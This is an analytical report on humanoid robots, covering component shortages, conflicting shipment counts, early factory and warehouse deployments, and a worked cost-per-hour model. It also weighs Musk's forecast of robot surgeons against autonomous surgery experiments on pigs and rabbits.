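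Speed reducers (the gear units in the joints) and roller screws are scarce because, until recently, hardly anyone needed them in the numbers humanoids would require. The world installs roughly half a million industrial robots a year. If each has six geared joints, that makes three million reducers. A million humanoids with 20 geared joints each, not counting their hands, would need 20 million. The roller screw industry is even smaller. Its suppliers grind threads to within a few thousandths of a millimetre on specialised machines, and they have to wait for more of these machines to be built before they can expand. Higher orders will solve the shortage, but it will take years.

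The magnets in the motors are a political problem because China makes about nine-tenths of the strongest kind. These contain neodymium, a rare-earth metal, and makers often add dysprosium or terbium so that the magnets keep their strength when the motor gets hot. In April 2025, China began to require export licences for several rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, and for magnets that contain them. Musk told investors that month that the rules had affected Optimus and that China wanted assurances that the magnets weren't for military use. The rules probably didn't cause Tesla's pause in purchases that summer, since Tom's Hardware noted that the report of the pause attributed it to motors, transmissions and batteries and didn't mention rare earths.

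If each robot uses 3 kilograms of magnets, a million robots would need 3,000 tonnes, less than 2% of what the world makes in a year. Todd's billion robots a year would need three million tonnes, over ten times current production. Companies can build motors with ordinary ferrite magnets instead, but these are only about a third as strong, so the motors have to be bigger and heavier, which is a serious drawback in a robot arm.

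### Which limits will give way first

McKinsey wants the industry to tackle safety first, then running time, then dexterity and finally cost. That is an order of priority for getting robots into workplaces. Ranked by how hard they are to remove, from easiest to hardest, the hardware limits look quite different:

| Limit | Would higher volume remove it? | Would better software? | Does it need new engineering? |
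|---|---|---|---|
| Battery life | Makes spare batteries cheaper | Somewhat | Little, since swapping already works |
| Reducers and roller screws | Yes, over several years | No | Little |
| Magnets | Only with more factories outside China | No | Only to replace rare earths |
| Overheating motors | No | Somewhat | Some |
| Touch sensing | Makes sensors cheaper | Partly, by relying on vision | Yes |
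| Durable hands | Shows faster what breaks | Somewhat, through gentler movements | Yes |
| Falls near people | Supplies the evidence of safety | Makes falls rarer | Yes, plus a standard |

The order of the last two is debatable. Falls come last because no software can reduce the energy of a heavy robot when it falls, and because approval depends on people outside the company. But worn-out hands will hold back the first large fleets more, because a factory can keep people away from a robot that might fall but can't use one with broken hands.

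One reply is that simpler hands would avoid both hand problems. The teleoperated house-cleaning robots that Hausman remembers and Physical Intelligence's Robot Olympics results support this, because both needed only basic grippers.

Simple hands also last longer. Two grippers with one motor each have 2 motors, compared with 50 in Optimus. With the same 50,000-hour motors, the grippers would break down once every 25,000 hours, or more than six years at 4,000 hours a year, instead of every 1,000 hours. A gripper can also beat a human hand at some jobs, such as driving in a screw, which it can do without letting go if its wrist turns without limit.

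Two-jawed grippers are enough for a large share of factory and warehouse jobs, but they give weaker support to the claim that one robot will do nearly all physical work. A two-jawed gripper can't hold a spray bottle and squeeze its trigger, or feel for keys at the bottom of a bag. The robot can often work around this by using its other arm, or by putting the object down and picking it up again, but that takes time. Choosing grippers also gives up one of the arguments for the human shape, since recordings of people are easiest to copy with human-like fingers.

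Tesla's choice of the difficult hand also affects its plans for training data. The company plans to build the robots for its Optimus Academy while the hand's design is still changing, so the skills they learn with the current version will have to transfer to later ones. π0.7's shirt folding shows that skills can transfer between different arms, but both of those robots had simple grippers and no sense of touch. A new hand with different tendons, softer fingertips and a new sensing glove would be a much bigger change.

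## How many humanoids are being built, what work they do and what it costs

Humanoids are being mass-produced even though their hands are fragile. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body that recently began counting humanoids, found that makers sold about 7,000 of them for industrial and professional use in 2025, according to Reuters' *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (2026). That is far fewer than the roughly 542,000 conventional industrial robots that companies installed in 2024, but the number is rising fast. The market research firm Counterpoint estimates that makers shipped over 38,000 humanoids in the first nine months of 2026, including over 16,000 in the third quarter, as Infox.ru's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026) reports.

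Nearly all of these robots come from China. The five largest makers that quarter were all Chinese and accounted for about 85% of shipments. American makers such as Figure and Tesla each shipped a few hundred robots or fewer in 2025, according to figures from the research firm Omdia reported in Fortune (2026).

### Why the counts disagree

Estimates of humanoid robot numbers for the same period can differ by a factor of two or more. For 2025, TechNode (2026) reports Omdia's count, and the German research institute MERICS gives a figure for Chinese production. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* and IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) give higher estimates. For the first half of 2026, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) compares three counts, one of them from a Chinese industry alliance, and Koetsier's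 *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026) gives IDC's count.

| Period | Source of the count | What it covers | Humanoids |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | IFR | sales for industrial and professional use | about 7,000 |
| 2025 | MERICS | production in China | 12,800 |
| 2025 | Omdia | shipments | about 13,000 |
| 2025 | Counterpoint | installations | 16,000 |
| 2025 | IDC | shipments | over 18,000 |
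| First half of 2026 | Smart Analytics Global | shipments | 19,100 |
| First half of 2026 | Counterpoint | shipments | over 22,000 |
| First half of 2026 | IDC | shipments | nearly 25,000 |
| First half of 2026 | Chinese industry alliance | shipments by Chinese makers alone | over 30,000 |

One reason is that the organisations counting humanoids disagree on which robots to include. For the IFR, a humanoid must look human-like and work autonomously in a place designed for people, but it doesn't need legs. The IFR leaves out consumer and military robots, and it classifies medical robots separately. If a hobbyist buys the cheapest humanoid from the Chinese maker Unitree, which costs $4,900, another organisation may count it as a shipment while the IFR doesn't count it as a sale.

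Makers also build robots they never sell. Morgan Stanley's forecast covers only sales to outside customers, not prototypes, trials or robots that a company keeps for itself, according to the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026). Tesla was reportedly building several hundred Optimus robots a week in August 2026. At 300 a week, it would build 3,900 in a quarter, enough for third place in Counterpoint's ranking. Tesla isn't in the top five, most likely because robots that stay inside the company don't count as shipments.

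A shipped robot may not be at work yet, either. Counterpoint's figures imply that the Chinese maker Galbot shipped about 1,900 humanoids in the first nine months of 2026. Modern Robotics' *China's humanoid robot makers explained* (2026) reports that a Galbot executive told El País the company had deployed more than 1,200 in total. Timing may explain part of the gap.

Analysts' estimates can be partly checked against company documents. In January 2026, Omdia estimated that Unitree had shipped 4,200 robots in 2025, but Unitree later reported 5,215 in its prospectus. Counterpoint came closer with UBTech, another Chinese maker. It estimated UBTech's share at 4.4% in the first half of 2026, or about 970 robots, and the company's half-year report lists 921 full-size humanoids sold.

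The counts agree much more closely on growth. Counterpoint estimates that shipments almost quadrupled in a year, while IDC estimates that they rose more than fivefold. By Counterpoint's figures, shipments in the third quarter of 2026 were about 45% above the quarterly average for the first half, a pace a little slower than doubling every six months.

### Tesla's production line

On 21 October 2026, Tesla announced that it had started making Optimus at its factory in Fremont, California, in space where it used to build the Model S and Model X. 易 reports that Tesla said these were its first humanoids to meet its quality standard for mass production. The company designed the line to make a million robots a year, and wants a second one in Texas to eventually make ten million.

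Tesla hasn't disclosed how many robots the Fremont line makes. Its quarterly report left the entry for Optimus capacity blank and gave no figures for orders or revenue. The company described the line as in an "early ramp" and set no production target, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla Starts Optimus Production Without Giving an Output Target* (2026).

Musk's longer-term target is 20,000 robots a week, which he said in October was at least a year away. That is about a million a year, the full capacity of the first line. Tesla would then build more humanoids in a week than Counterpoint counted worldwide in the third quarter. If Tesla currently makes 400 a week, it has to increase its output fiftyfold to reach the target.

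Musk also told investors that Tesla would not deliver robots to other companies until about the end of 2027, which Lambert treats as a delay. Until then, Tesla will be one of the largest builders of humanoids but will have hardly any customers for them. In December, Musk again said that he expected a useful Optimus at scale in the fourth quarter of 2027, but he gave no number (Hale, 2026, *Musk Says Optimus Will Be Built at Scale by Late 2027*). The forecast will be hard to check, because Tesla could call either 5,000 or 500,000 robots "at scale".

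### Who buys humanoids

Most humanoids that customers do buy aren't doing the physical work that the forecasts are about. Counterpoint Research (2026) breaks down shipments for the first half of 2026 by use, and the numbers of robots follow from its total of 22,000:

| Use | Share of shipments | Robots |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment, data collection and research | over 60% | over 13,000 |
| Reception, guidance and other services | about 19% | about 4,200 |
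| Manufacturing | 13% | about 2,900 |
| Warehousing and logistics | 5% | about 1,100 |

Factories and warehouses therefore received at most 18% of the robots, or about 4,000. That is more than in 2025, when IDC found that over 85% of humanoids went to performances, education, data collection and guided tours. Factory robots also tend to cost more, so their share of revenue is larger than their share of units. Manufacturing and warehousing brought in 23% of the industry's revenue in 2025, according to Counterpoint Research's *Chinese Enterprises Leading Global Commercialization Wave of Humanoid Robots*.

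TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) gives a very different breakdown, with industrial and commercial uses making up over 70% of shipments in the same half-year. Much of the difference may come from the word "commercial", which covers robots that shopping centres rent to dance for customers, even though these don't replace warehouse workers. Counterpoint's categories are more useful here because they separate entertainment from factory work.

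Even the 18% probably overstates the share of humanoids doing paid physical work. Ethan Qi of Counterpoint says most humanoids in factories, warehouses and logistics are still in experimental projects. Carmakers were among the first buyers, but Susanne Bieller, the IFR's secretary general, told Reuters that their pilots usually had fewer than ten robots. She also said many of the humanoids sold in 2025 did no productive work, because research institutions had bought them or companies were using them to generate training data.

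AgiBot, the largest maker, says it has sold more than 20,000 robots and has more than 1,000 working in Chinese factories, or about 5%. If AgiBot is typical, the overall share doing paid factory work is closer to that than to 18%. Some service robots also do physical work. Galbot's robots fetch medicines in pharmacies, and its project with the delivery company Meituan has moved from a pilot to regular operation. Xinhua's *IPO, athletic feats and mass deployment show China's robot momentum* (2026) reported that they were in nearly 100 stores in August, and the Galbot executive who spoke to El País said about 200.

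Even on generous assumptions, the humanoids working in factories and warehouses would replace only about 6,800 people. This estimate assumes that 18% of the 38,000 robots shipped by September went to such sites, and that each does as much work as one full-time employee. According to HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*, the Japanese retailer Aeon alone added more than 11,000 employees in the same year that it opened a logistics hub with over 90 robots.

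The recent growth hasn't come mainly from factory work either. UBTech shipped about 3,200 humanoids in the third quarter, compared with fewer than 500 in an average quarter of the first half. This rise accounts for more than half of the industry's increase, and Infox.ru links it to a new series of robots that deal with visitors. AgiBot's shipments stayed roughly flat at about 4,600, and the company expects to have almost 1,000 robots in Chimelong's theme parks in China by the end of the year.

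Robots in training-data centres are useful because the claim about robot learning depends on the data they collect. The Chinese maker Leju has sold robots to several of these centres. But this demand will last only as long as someone pays for data that doesn't yet earn any money. Investment in China's humanoid industry fell from 35.4 billion yuan in June 2026 to 8.7 billion in October, according to Caixin figures in Modern Robotics. June was a peak, so the fall may exaggerate the trend.

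Demand now seems to limit the growth of humanoid robots more than factory capacity does. AgiBot took more than two years to make its first 5,000 robots and six months to make the next 10,000. Its head of supply chain, Zhan Kun, said in July that manufacturing capacity was no longer the main bottleneck, according to China Daily's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026). The harder problem was finding enough jobs where the robots would pay for themselves. Li (2026) likewise concludes in *China's humanoid robot race, Part 1* that mass production has outpaced proven demand. Zhan still worried about supplies of core materials such as chips, and factory capacity could become the main limit again if robots got much better at their jobs.

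Governments may also slow the spread of robots and skills across borders. From the end of December 2026, Chinese companies will need a licence to export robot software, joints and large legged machines, Modern Robotics reports. A company might have to wait for a licence before sending a skill to a robot abroad, though it could still copy that skill to a thousand robots in China overnight.

### What the working robots have done

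Figure has published one of the most detailed records of a humanoid at work. Its Figure 02 robots spent about eleven months at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, moving sheet-metal parts from racks to a welding fixture. Figure reported in November 2025 that the robots had loaded more than 90,000 parts in over 1,250 hours and helped build more than 30,000 cars. The company's targets were to load three parts within an 84-second cycle, place more than 99% of parts correctly and need no interventions during a shift.

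At three parts per cycle and 84 seconds per cycle, 90,000 parts take 30,000 cycles, or about 700 hours. In the other 550 hours, the robots were presumably waiting for the line or working more slowly. The robots only need to keep up with the line, but a person at the same station could use the spare time for other jobs. Figure published its target for interventions but no log of how often people actually stepped in, which a buyer would most want to know.

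Agility Robotics has a longer record with a simpler task. At a warehouse in Georgia run by the logistics company GXO, its Digit robots lift plastic containers from wheeled robots and put them on a conveyor. They had moved 100,000 containers by November 2025, after more than a year of commercial work. If a person moves one container a minute, the same work would take one full-time employee about 1,700 hours, or ten months. The deployment shows that a customer will pay for a humanoid, but not that the robots save much labour. Agility has since signed a contract with the farm-equipment maker AGCO to put Digit in a Kansas factory in 2027, HumanoidMegaHub reports.

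AgiBot ran a much more intensive test from 23 to 28 June 2026. Eight of its robots worked around the clock, loading, unloading and moving tablets on a production line at Longcheer Technology in Nanchang. That is up to 1,150 robot-hours in six days, nearly as many as Figure's robots ran in eleven months. AgiBot says the robots were accurate to within a millimetre and distinguished good products from faulty ones every time. That sorting is mainly a test of vision, though, and China Daily gives no figures for dropped tablets, how often people intervened or the robots' speed compared with a person's.

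AgiBot's first workstation took about four months to set up, while later copies took one to two weeks. This is good evidence for the copying claim, because most of the work on the first station didn't have to be repeated. But sending the software to another robot takes minutes, so the rest of the week or two presumably goes on installing, adjusting and testing equipment around the robot. A better model won't remove all of that work.

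UBTech has sold more full-size humanoids for factory work than most of its rivals, mainly to makers of cars and electronics. It has raised its 2026 shipment target for the Walker S series from between 2,000 and 3,000 robots to 5,000. Michael Tam, its chief brand officer, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that the robots were 30 to 50% as productive as people, and only at certain tasks, such as stacking boxes and checking quality. This is probably not an underestimate, since UBTech has an incentive to overstate how well its robots work. But the figure is almost a year old, and robot software has improved a lot since then.

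### Amazon's robots

Amazon has more than a million robots and can test new ones in its own warehouses. By December 2026, it was running FAR-1, a robot model with 62 billion parameters, on about 500 robots in its operations, according to HumanoidMegaHub. FAR-1 is about twelve times the size of π0.7. Few, if any, of Amazon's working robots have a human shape, so the deployment supports the idea that general models can spread without humanoids. Five hundred robots is a serious deployment, but only about one in every 2,000 that Amazon owns. The count also doesn't measure how many jobs the model can do or how often people have to help it.

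A large company can also abandon a robot quickly. In October 2025, Amazon introduced Blue Jay, a system of several robotic arms that combined the work of three separate stations. According to *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna, Amazon's latest robotics and AI technology* (Greenawalt, 2025), engineers took it from concept to production in just over a year, compared with three or more years for earlier systems. At a test site in South Carolina, it could pick, store and sort about 75% of the types of item Amazon stocks. Four months later, Amazon added a note to the announcement saying it no longer used Blue Jay.

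The note gives no reason. Handling 75% of item types may not have been enough, because someone still has to handle the other quarter, or the system may have been too expensive or too hard to maintain. Amazon says it will keep using the underlying technology elsewhere, so the skills may remain in use without the original machine, which would fit the copying claim. The case is also a reason not to treat a launch in a real warehouse as proof that a robot pays for itself.

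### What an hour of robot work costs

A customer who wants to replace human labour needs to know what a human-equivalent hour costs:

cost per human-equivalent hour = (total cost of the robot ÷ hours it works + supervision per hour) ÷ speed compared with a person

Suppose a robot costs $60,000 over its lifetime, including maintenance and electricity, and works for 12,000 hours, or three years at 4,000 hours a year. The machine then costs $5 per hour. If a supervisor who costs $30 an hour looks after five robots, that adds $6. The robot works at half a person's speed, so the customer has to pay for two robot-hours to get one hour's worth of human work:

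($60,000 ÷ 12,000 + $6) ÷ 0.5 = $22

An American manual worker on $40,000 a year earns about $20 an hour, and costs the employer more once taxes and insurance are included. On these assumptions, the robot would roughly break even. The robot could be worth more to a factory that can't find night-shift workers.

To see which term matters most, it helps to make each one twice as good or twice as bad while leaving the others alone:

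| What changes | Twice as good | Twice as bad |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the robot ($30,000 or $120,000) | $17 | $32 |
| Working life (24,000 or 6,000 hours) | $17 | $32 |
| Supervision ($3 or $12 an hour) | $16 | $34 |
| Speed (100% or 25% of a person's) | $11 | $44 |

Speed has by far the largest effect because a slower robot takes more hours to do the same work, which raises both of the other costs. The robot's price matters little. Even if the maker gave the robot away and paid for all its repairs, an hour of human-equivalent work would still cost $12. At full price, a robot that matched a person's speed and needed no supervision would cost $5 an hour.

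The table slightly overstates the savings from speed, however. If a robot works twice as fast but fails at the same share of its tasks, it fails twice as often per hour. Supervision then rises from $6 to $12, and the cost falls to $17 instead of $11. The customer gets the full saving only if the faster robot also fails at a smaller share of its tasks.

Making a robot more reliable can save more money than getting it for free. If a robot starts a task every 15.5 seconds and a supervisor needs two minutes to sort out each failure, supervision costs about $9.30 per robot-hour at a 96% success rate and about $2.30 at 99%. If nothing else changes, this improvement cuts the cost of a human-equivalent hour from $29 to $15, a saving of $14, while a free robot would save only $10. Better software could bring this saving to every robot in a fleet at once, whereas cheaper manufacturing lowers the cost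 of new robots only.

The assumption of 12,000 working hours also needs evidence. Figure's robots at BMW had run for about a tenth of that when the company published its results. The one-armed Sawyer robot ran for over 35,000 hours, but it had no legs or complicated hands. In the example, a $5,000 pair of hands that lasted only 1,000 hours would double the machine's cost per hour and raise the cost of a human-equivalent hour to about $32.

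Actual prices vary widely. Unitree sold its humanoids for an average of about 166,400 yuan (roughly $24,000) in 2025, but most of them went to research, education and entertainment. UBTech's revenue from full-size humanoids in the first half of 2026 comes to about 640,000 yuan ($95,000) per robot. That includes services, so the robots themselves cost less. If a customer spent $95,000 in total on a robot that worked for 12,000 hours, with supervision costing $6 an hour, the equivalent of an hour of human work would cost $28 if the robot worked at half a person's speed and $46 at 30%.

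Some forecasts are far lower. The consultancy Roland Berger (2026) projects that advanced humanoids will cost $20,000 to $30,000, including training, and about $2 an hour to operate. The purchase price alone would come to just over $2 an hour for a $25,000 robot that worked for 12,000 hours, which leaves almost nothing for supervision. The forecast also assumes that the robot works as fast as a person. If supervision cost $6 an hour and the robot worked at half a person's speed, it would cost about $16 per human-equivalent hour.

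Robots also have to be cheaper to compete in China, where most are made. If factory workers and supervisors there cost $7 an hour, one supervisor for five robots adds only $1.40 per robot-hour. The $60,000 robot would then cost about $13 per human-equivalent hour, almost twice what a worker costs. To match the wage while working at half a worker's speed, the robot's lifetime cost would have to fall to about $25,000.

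## Will robots outperform surgeons within a few years?

A surgeon who cuts the wrong duct can't undo the cut, yet Musk has made one of his most specific forecasts about surgery. In 2025 he wrote on X that robots would overtake good surgeons within a few years and the best ones within about five, according to Fox Business' *Elon Musk predicts robots will outshine even the best surgeons*. In January 2026, Diamandis asked him when Optimus would be a better surgeon than the best surgeons. Musk answered "Three years", then added "three years at scale", as quoted in The Independent's *Elon Musk says AI surgeons will be better than humans*. He said there would probably be more Optimus robots that were great surgeons than there were surgeons on Earth, which Fortune reported as a prediction for 2030.

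Taken literally, the three years end in January 2029, so the new forecast is about a year earlier than the old one. It is also about Tesla's own humanoid instead of robots in general. The world has more than a million surgeons, so even at its target of 20,000 robots a week, Tesla would have to devote a year's production to surgery to meet the forecast.

Musk's reasons are that great surgeons are scarce, take a very long time to train, make mistakes and struggle to keep up with new knowledge. Those are good reasons to want robot surgeons, but they don't show that robots will be ready soon.

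Arthur Caplan, a bioethicist at New York University, told The Independent that the claim was "not credible". He thinks human bodies vary too much for accurate programming, and that it would take years to compare patients' outcomes. The first objection applies less to the newest surgical robots, which learn from demonstrations instead of following a program, but the second is much harder to answer. Caplan also argued that robot taxis still couldn't drive safely in cities, although Waymo's already carried passengers. Michael Yip, a roboticist who works with surgeons, expects humanoids to relieve the shortage of skilled health workers eventually, but not soon, according to UC San Diego's *The robot will see you now*.

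### Levels of surgical autonomy

The best-known surgical robot, Intuitive's da Vinci, does nothing by itself. The surgeon sits at a console, watches video from a camera inside the patient and moves two hand controllers, and the robot's thin instruments follow. Surgeons performed about 3.15 million operations this way in 2025. *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room* (Nordqvist, 2026) reported in September 2026 that the latest da Vinci had won European clearance for force feedback, which helps the surgeon feel the tissue but doesn't make the robot more independent.

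Researchers rank surgical robots by how much they do on their own:

| Level | What the robot does | What the surgeon does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Copies the surgeon's movements | Controls everything | da Vinci, on scales that start at 0 |
| 1 | Assists, for instance by keeping an instrument within limits | Controls the instruments continuously | da Vinci, on scales that start at 1 |
| 2 | Does one task, such as a row of stitches | Starts the task and supervises | AquaBeam, which removes prostate tissue with a water jet |
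| 3 | Proposes a plan and carries it out | Chooses or approves the plan | TSolution One, which mills bone for knee and hip implants |
| 4 | Makes medical decisions | Supervises | None with US clearance by the end of 2023 |
| 5 | Performs the whole operation | Nothing | None |

*Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) found 49 surgical robots in US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) records from 2015 to 2023. Of these, 42 had level 1 autonomy, four had level 2 and three had level 3. The level 3 robots mill bone, take prostate biopsies and harvest hair follicles.

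The levels are less precise than they look. *Surgery 4.0* puts both bone milling and laser eye surgery at level 4. In laser eye surgery, the surgeon sets the parameters and the laser then reshapes the cornea in a programmed sequence. A headline about a "level 4" robot could therefore describe a kind of machine hospitals have used for years.

These machines already do some narrow tasks more precisely than any surgeon could by hand. But bone is rigid, and the surgeon fixes the eye to the laser before it starts, so the target stays still and the software can work from a plan made in advance.

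Musk's own example, the robot his company Neuralink uses to insert electrode threads into the brain, is another machine of this kind. The threads are too fine for human hands. The robot was built for that one job, and in the first operations human surgeons opened the skull. Its success is good evidence for specialised machines but not much evidence for a humanoid with general-purpose hands. Precise insertion also doesn't guarantee that the threads will stay in place. Threads later pulled out of the first patient's brain, and only about 15% stayed in, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Fox Business. Neuralink observed no such problem in the second patient.

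### From pig intestines to live rabbits

Intestines stretch, slide and move with every breath. *Autonomous Robotic Laparoscopic Surgery for Intestinal Anastomosis* (Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues, 2022) describes a robot called STAR that sewed two ends of a pig's small intestine together through small openings in the abdomen. One arm held a motorised suturing tool and the other held cameras. The robot navigated using markers on the tissue that show up in near-infrared light, and a neural network tracked them to detect pauses in the animal's breathing.

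During a pause, the software measured the tissue and proposed two plans for the stitches. The operator approved one. STAR then placed a stitch, waited for an assistant to clear away the loose thread, pulled the stitch tight and measured the tissue again. If the tissue had moved by more than 3 millimetres, the software signalled that a new plan was needed.

On artificial bowel, STAR's stitches were more consistent and accurate than those of expert surgeons working by hand or with a da Vinci robot, though the team had only four or five samples per method. STAR completed more than 83% of the suturing on its own, compared with 58% for an earlier version that worked on intestine held outside the body. When STAR missed a stitch, the operator adjusted the robot's position and repeated the stitch.

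The review *Artificial intelligence in improving the outcome of surgical treatment in colorectal cancer* gives a lower figure for tests in live animals, where about 66% of stitches were correct at the first attempt. At that rate, a person would have to help with about seven of every 20 stitches. The live test covered only four pigs, according to *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery*.

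Three years later, a team that included one of STAR's developers replaced the hand-written planning with learning. In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave a da Vinci robot two models that divide the work much as π0.7's do. The higher-level model gives instructions such as "move the left gripper closer to me". The team recorded about 18,000 demonstrations on more than 30 pig gallbladders (*SRT-H* project web page, 2025). In some, the demonstrator deliberately missed a grasp or misaligned the grippers and then showed the robot how to recover.

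The team tested the robot on eight new gallbladders already removed from the animals. The robot had to clip and cut the tubes that connect the gallbladder to the body, which *Robot autonomously performs gallbladder surgery using AI trained on surgical videos* (Iversen, 2025) describes as a sequence of 17 tasks. It succeeded all eight times without human help. Once, it aimed one clip at two tubes, and the higher-level model corrected the mistake.

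Eight successes in a row are still compatible with a true failure rate of up to 31%. Errors also compound over long sequences. To complete 17 tasks in a row 90% of the time, a robot that couldn't recover from errors would need a 99.4% success rate on each one, which is why the recovery demonstrations matter so much. The robot also seems slow, since the team's videos run at 5 to 14 times normal speed.

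By early 2026, learned models were controlling surgical robots in live animals. *Supervised Mixture-of-Experts for Surgical Grasping and Retraction* (2026) shows a robot reaching for a live pig's bowel, grasping it and pulling it back while a surgeon handles another instrument.

In September, Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) went considerably further in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*. They attached small sensors to ordinary hand-held instruments to record how a surgeon rolled, tilted and pushed them and when the jaws closed. They then trained a model on just 135 minutes of recordings, covering 849 attempts at removing the appendix from four live rabbits. The model controlled two robot arms, one with a tool that cuts tissue with an electric current.

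The researchers let the model operate on four other live rabbits. In three of them, it went from approaching the appendix to cutting it off in 15 to 34 seconds, without the surgeon touching the instruments. In the fourth, one arm started in an awkward position, and the safety software stopped the arm before the model could act. A surgeon finished the operation by hand. All four rabbits were alive a week later.

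This is some of the best evidence for Musk's optimism. The robot made an irreversible cut in live, breathing animals after learning from little more than two hours of data. But it was tested on only four animals, so the true success rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 99%.

The surgeon also had to press a key to tell the model which of four stages it had reached. The researchers had built a vision model to identify the stage, but it agreed with the surgeon only 24.6% of the time, about as often as a random guess would. A better vision model may fix this fairly soon. *SutureBot* (2025), which adapts general robot models to suturing, includes a planner that identified the current task correctly in 89% of cases, though on recordings rather than in a live animal.

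Prediction error was a poor guide to surgical skill in Yee and colleagues' simulator tests. As the team let more of a model's vision network adapt to the task, its prediction error fell steadily, but the share of runs in which an instrument strayed more than a centimetre from its entry point in the abdomen rose from 6% to 69%. A small specialised model did far better on this task than GR00T-H, a general model for medical robots. None of the 24 versions of GR00T-H that the team tested ever closed the instrument's jaws on tissue.

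### What the experiments left out

In the rabbits and the pigs, people did much of the operation before the robot took over. They opened the abdomen, positioned the instruments and decided what to remove. In a real gallbladder operation, the surgeon first has to find the right tube under fat and scar tissue, and mistaking another tube for it is one of the most serious errors possible. The SRT-H robot practised on organs that were already outside the body, where there was much less to mistake for the right tube.

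The robots dealt with some complications and never met others:

| Difficulty | STAR | SRT-H | Rabbit appendix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breathing | Yes, with markers on the tissue | No | Yes |
| Bleeding | Markers visible through some blood | Dye that looked like blood | Cut with a current that also seals tissue |
| Varied anatomy | Four live pigs | Eight organs | Four live rabbits |
| Choosing the next step | Software proposed, operator approved | Yes | Surgeon pressed a key |

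Healthcare in Europe's *Robotic surgery performed on a realistic model of a gallbladder* reports that the robot coped with new starting positions and with dye that changed how the gallbladder looked. The dye was a useful test of vision, but real blood keeps flowing and can hide the vessel the surgeon needs to close. None of these experiments was designed to test whether a robot could stop serious bleeding.

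Laboratory animals are also more alike than patients are. *Hey Siri! Perform a type 3 hysterectomy* lists the difficulties of live anatomy, including organs with similar textures, tissue that changes shape, and intestines that move by themselves. It predicts that these will delay fully autonomous surgery for a long time. Robots have learned to handle some of these problems since the article appeared in 2021, but a patient with scars from three earlier operations could still be unlike anything in a robot's training data.

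Until robots can deal with emergencies, a surgeon has to stand by, which undermines Musk's argument about the shortage. A robot that needs a surgeon in the room reduces that surgeon's work but doesn't increase the number of patients treated. One surgeon could perhaps supervise several robots at once. If a surgeon supervised four operations and each needed help 5% of the time, two or more would need help at the same moment about 1.4% of the time, or roughly seven minutes in an eight-hour day. Even a short wait could be too long for a bleeding patient.

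### Where surgical data comes from

Training data is easier to collect for surgery than for most physical work, because da Vinci robots can record surgeons' movements during paid operations. An hour of recordings from each of the 3.15 million da Vinci operations in 2025 would have provided three times as much data as Dyna used for its largest model. Even a complication that occurs once in 1,000 operations would appear about 3,000 times a year.

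This supports Diamandis's argument that a robot surgeon could learn from every operation other robots perform. But the operations so far have used Intuitive's machines, not Tesla's. Optimus has different arms and hands, so even if Tesla got the recordings, it would have to adapt them. Hospitals and patients would also have to agree to the use of the data, and someone would have to link each recording to the patient's health months later. Otherwise, a model could learn to imitate an operation that looked neat but had a bad outcome.

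Video is still the only record of the surgeon's movements in most keyhole surgery. In a sample of US abdominal operations from 2012 to 2019, cited by Yee and colleagues, surgeons used hand-held instruments in about three-quarters of the minimally invasive ones. Software that estimates an instrument's position from video is typically off by several millimetres. In the simulator, a depth error of 2.7 millimetres reduced successful lifts of the appendix from 81% to 19%. Video alone is therefore a poor source of training data for fine movements. The number of demonstrations a robot needs also rises steeply as the task gets more precise.

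The sensors in the rabbit study are a cheap way around this, and surgeons could use them without buying a robot. But surgeons would have to use them on living patients. Training the model first on dead rabbits helped only when the researchers had little data from live ones.

### Does a human shape help?

Specialised surgical robots weigh about 1,800 pounds, and hospitals often have to refit an operating room to make space for them. The Unitree G1 humanoid weighs 60 pounds, costs a fraction as much and fits where a human assistant would stand, according to UC San Diego's *Surgeons Use Teleoperated Humanoid Robots to Perform Live Surgery*. The humanoid's backers hope to use such robots in small hospitals, on ships and in disaster areas.

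*In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (Liang, Thareja et al., July 2026) reports that a surgeon removed the gallbladders of two live pigs by teleoperating a G1. The surgeon spent 56 minutes at the controls in the first operation and 32 in the second, and the team had to set up or reposition the robot eight times and four times, respectively. In the second operation, some bile leaked and the liver bled, and the surgeon dealt with both. The clips had to be placed by hand because no clip tool fitted the robot.

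The main difficulty is that a keyhole instrument must pivot at the point where it enters the body, or it strains the tissue around the opening. The arms of a da Vinci surgical robot fix that pivot mechanically, but a humanoid has to locate it with its head camera and calculate movements that keep the instrument centred on it. Because the instrument acts as a lever, a small error at the wrist can become a large one at the tip. In bench tests, the tip strayed by 1.3 millimetres from a straight line and by 10.4 millimetres from a circle 80 millimetres wide. Surgical robots in hospitals are accurate to about one millimetre.

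One of the surgeons nevertheless told UC San Diego that the humanoid was just as precise as a specialised system, but the study's own comparison doesn't support this. In a test where 13 trained doctors moved pegs across a board, they averaged 118 seconds with a da Vinci and 560 with the humanoid. They took longer with hand-held instruments, at 878 seconds, but the usual time limit for this test is 300 seconds, so they were probably unfamiliar with the jointed hand tools they had to use. The university also announced that two humanoids had done one of the operations side by side, and ABC News' *Humanoid robots make history, perform 2 surgeries in pigs for 1st time* (2026) repeated this. According to the study, the second robot helped only briefly, and people did most of the assisting.

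Four members of the surgical team rated the robot's readiness for patients at 2.5 out of 5. They complained of its short reach, weak arms and occasional overheating. None of its parts could survive sterilisation in an autoclave, so the team pulled gloves over its arms. A larger humanoid such as Optimus would have more reach, but Tesla hasn't yet built a hand that lasts in a factory, let alone one that hospitals can sterilise.

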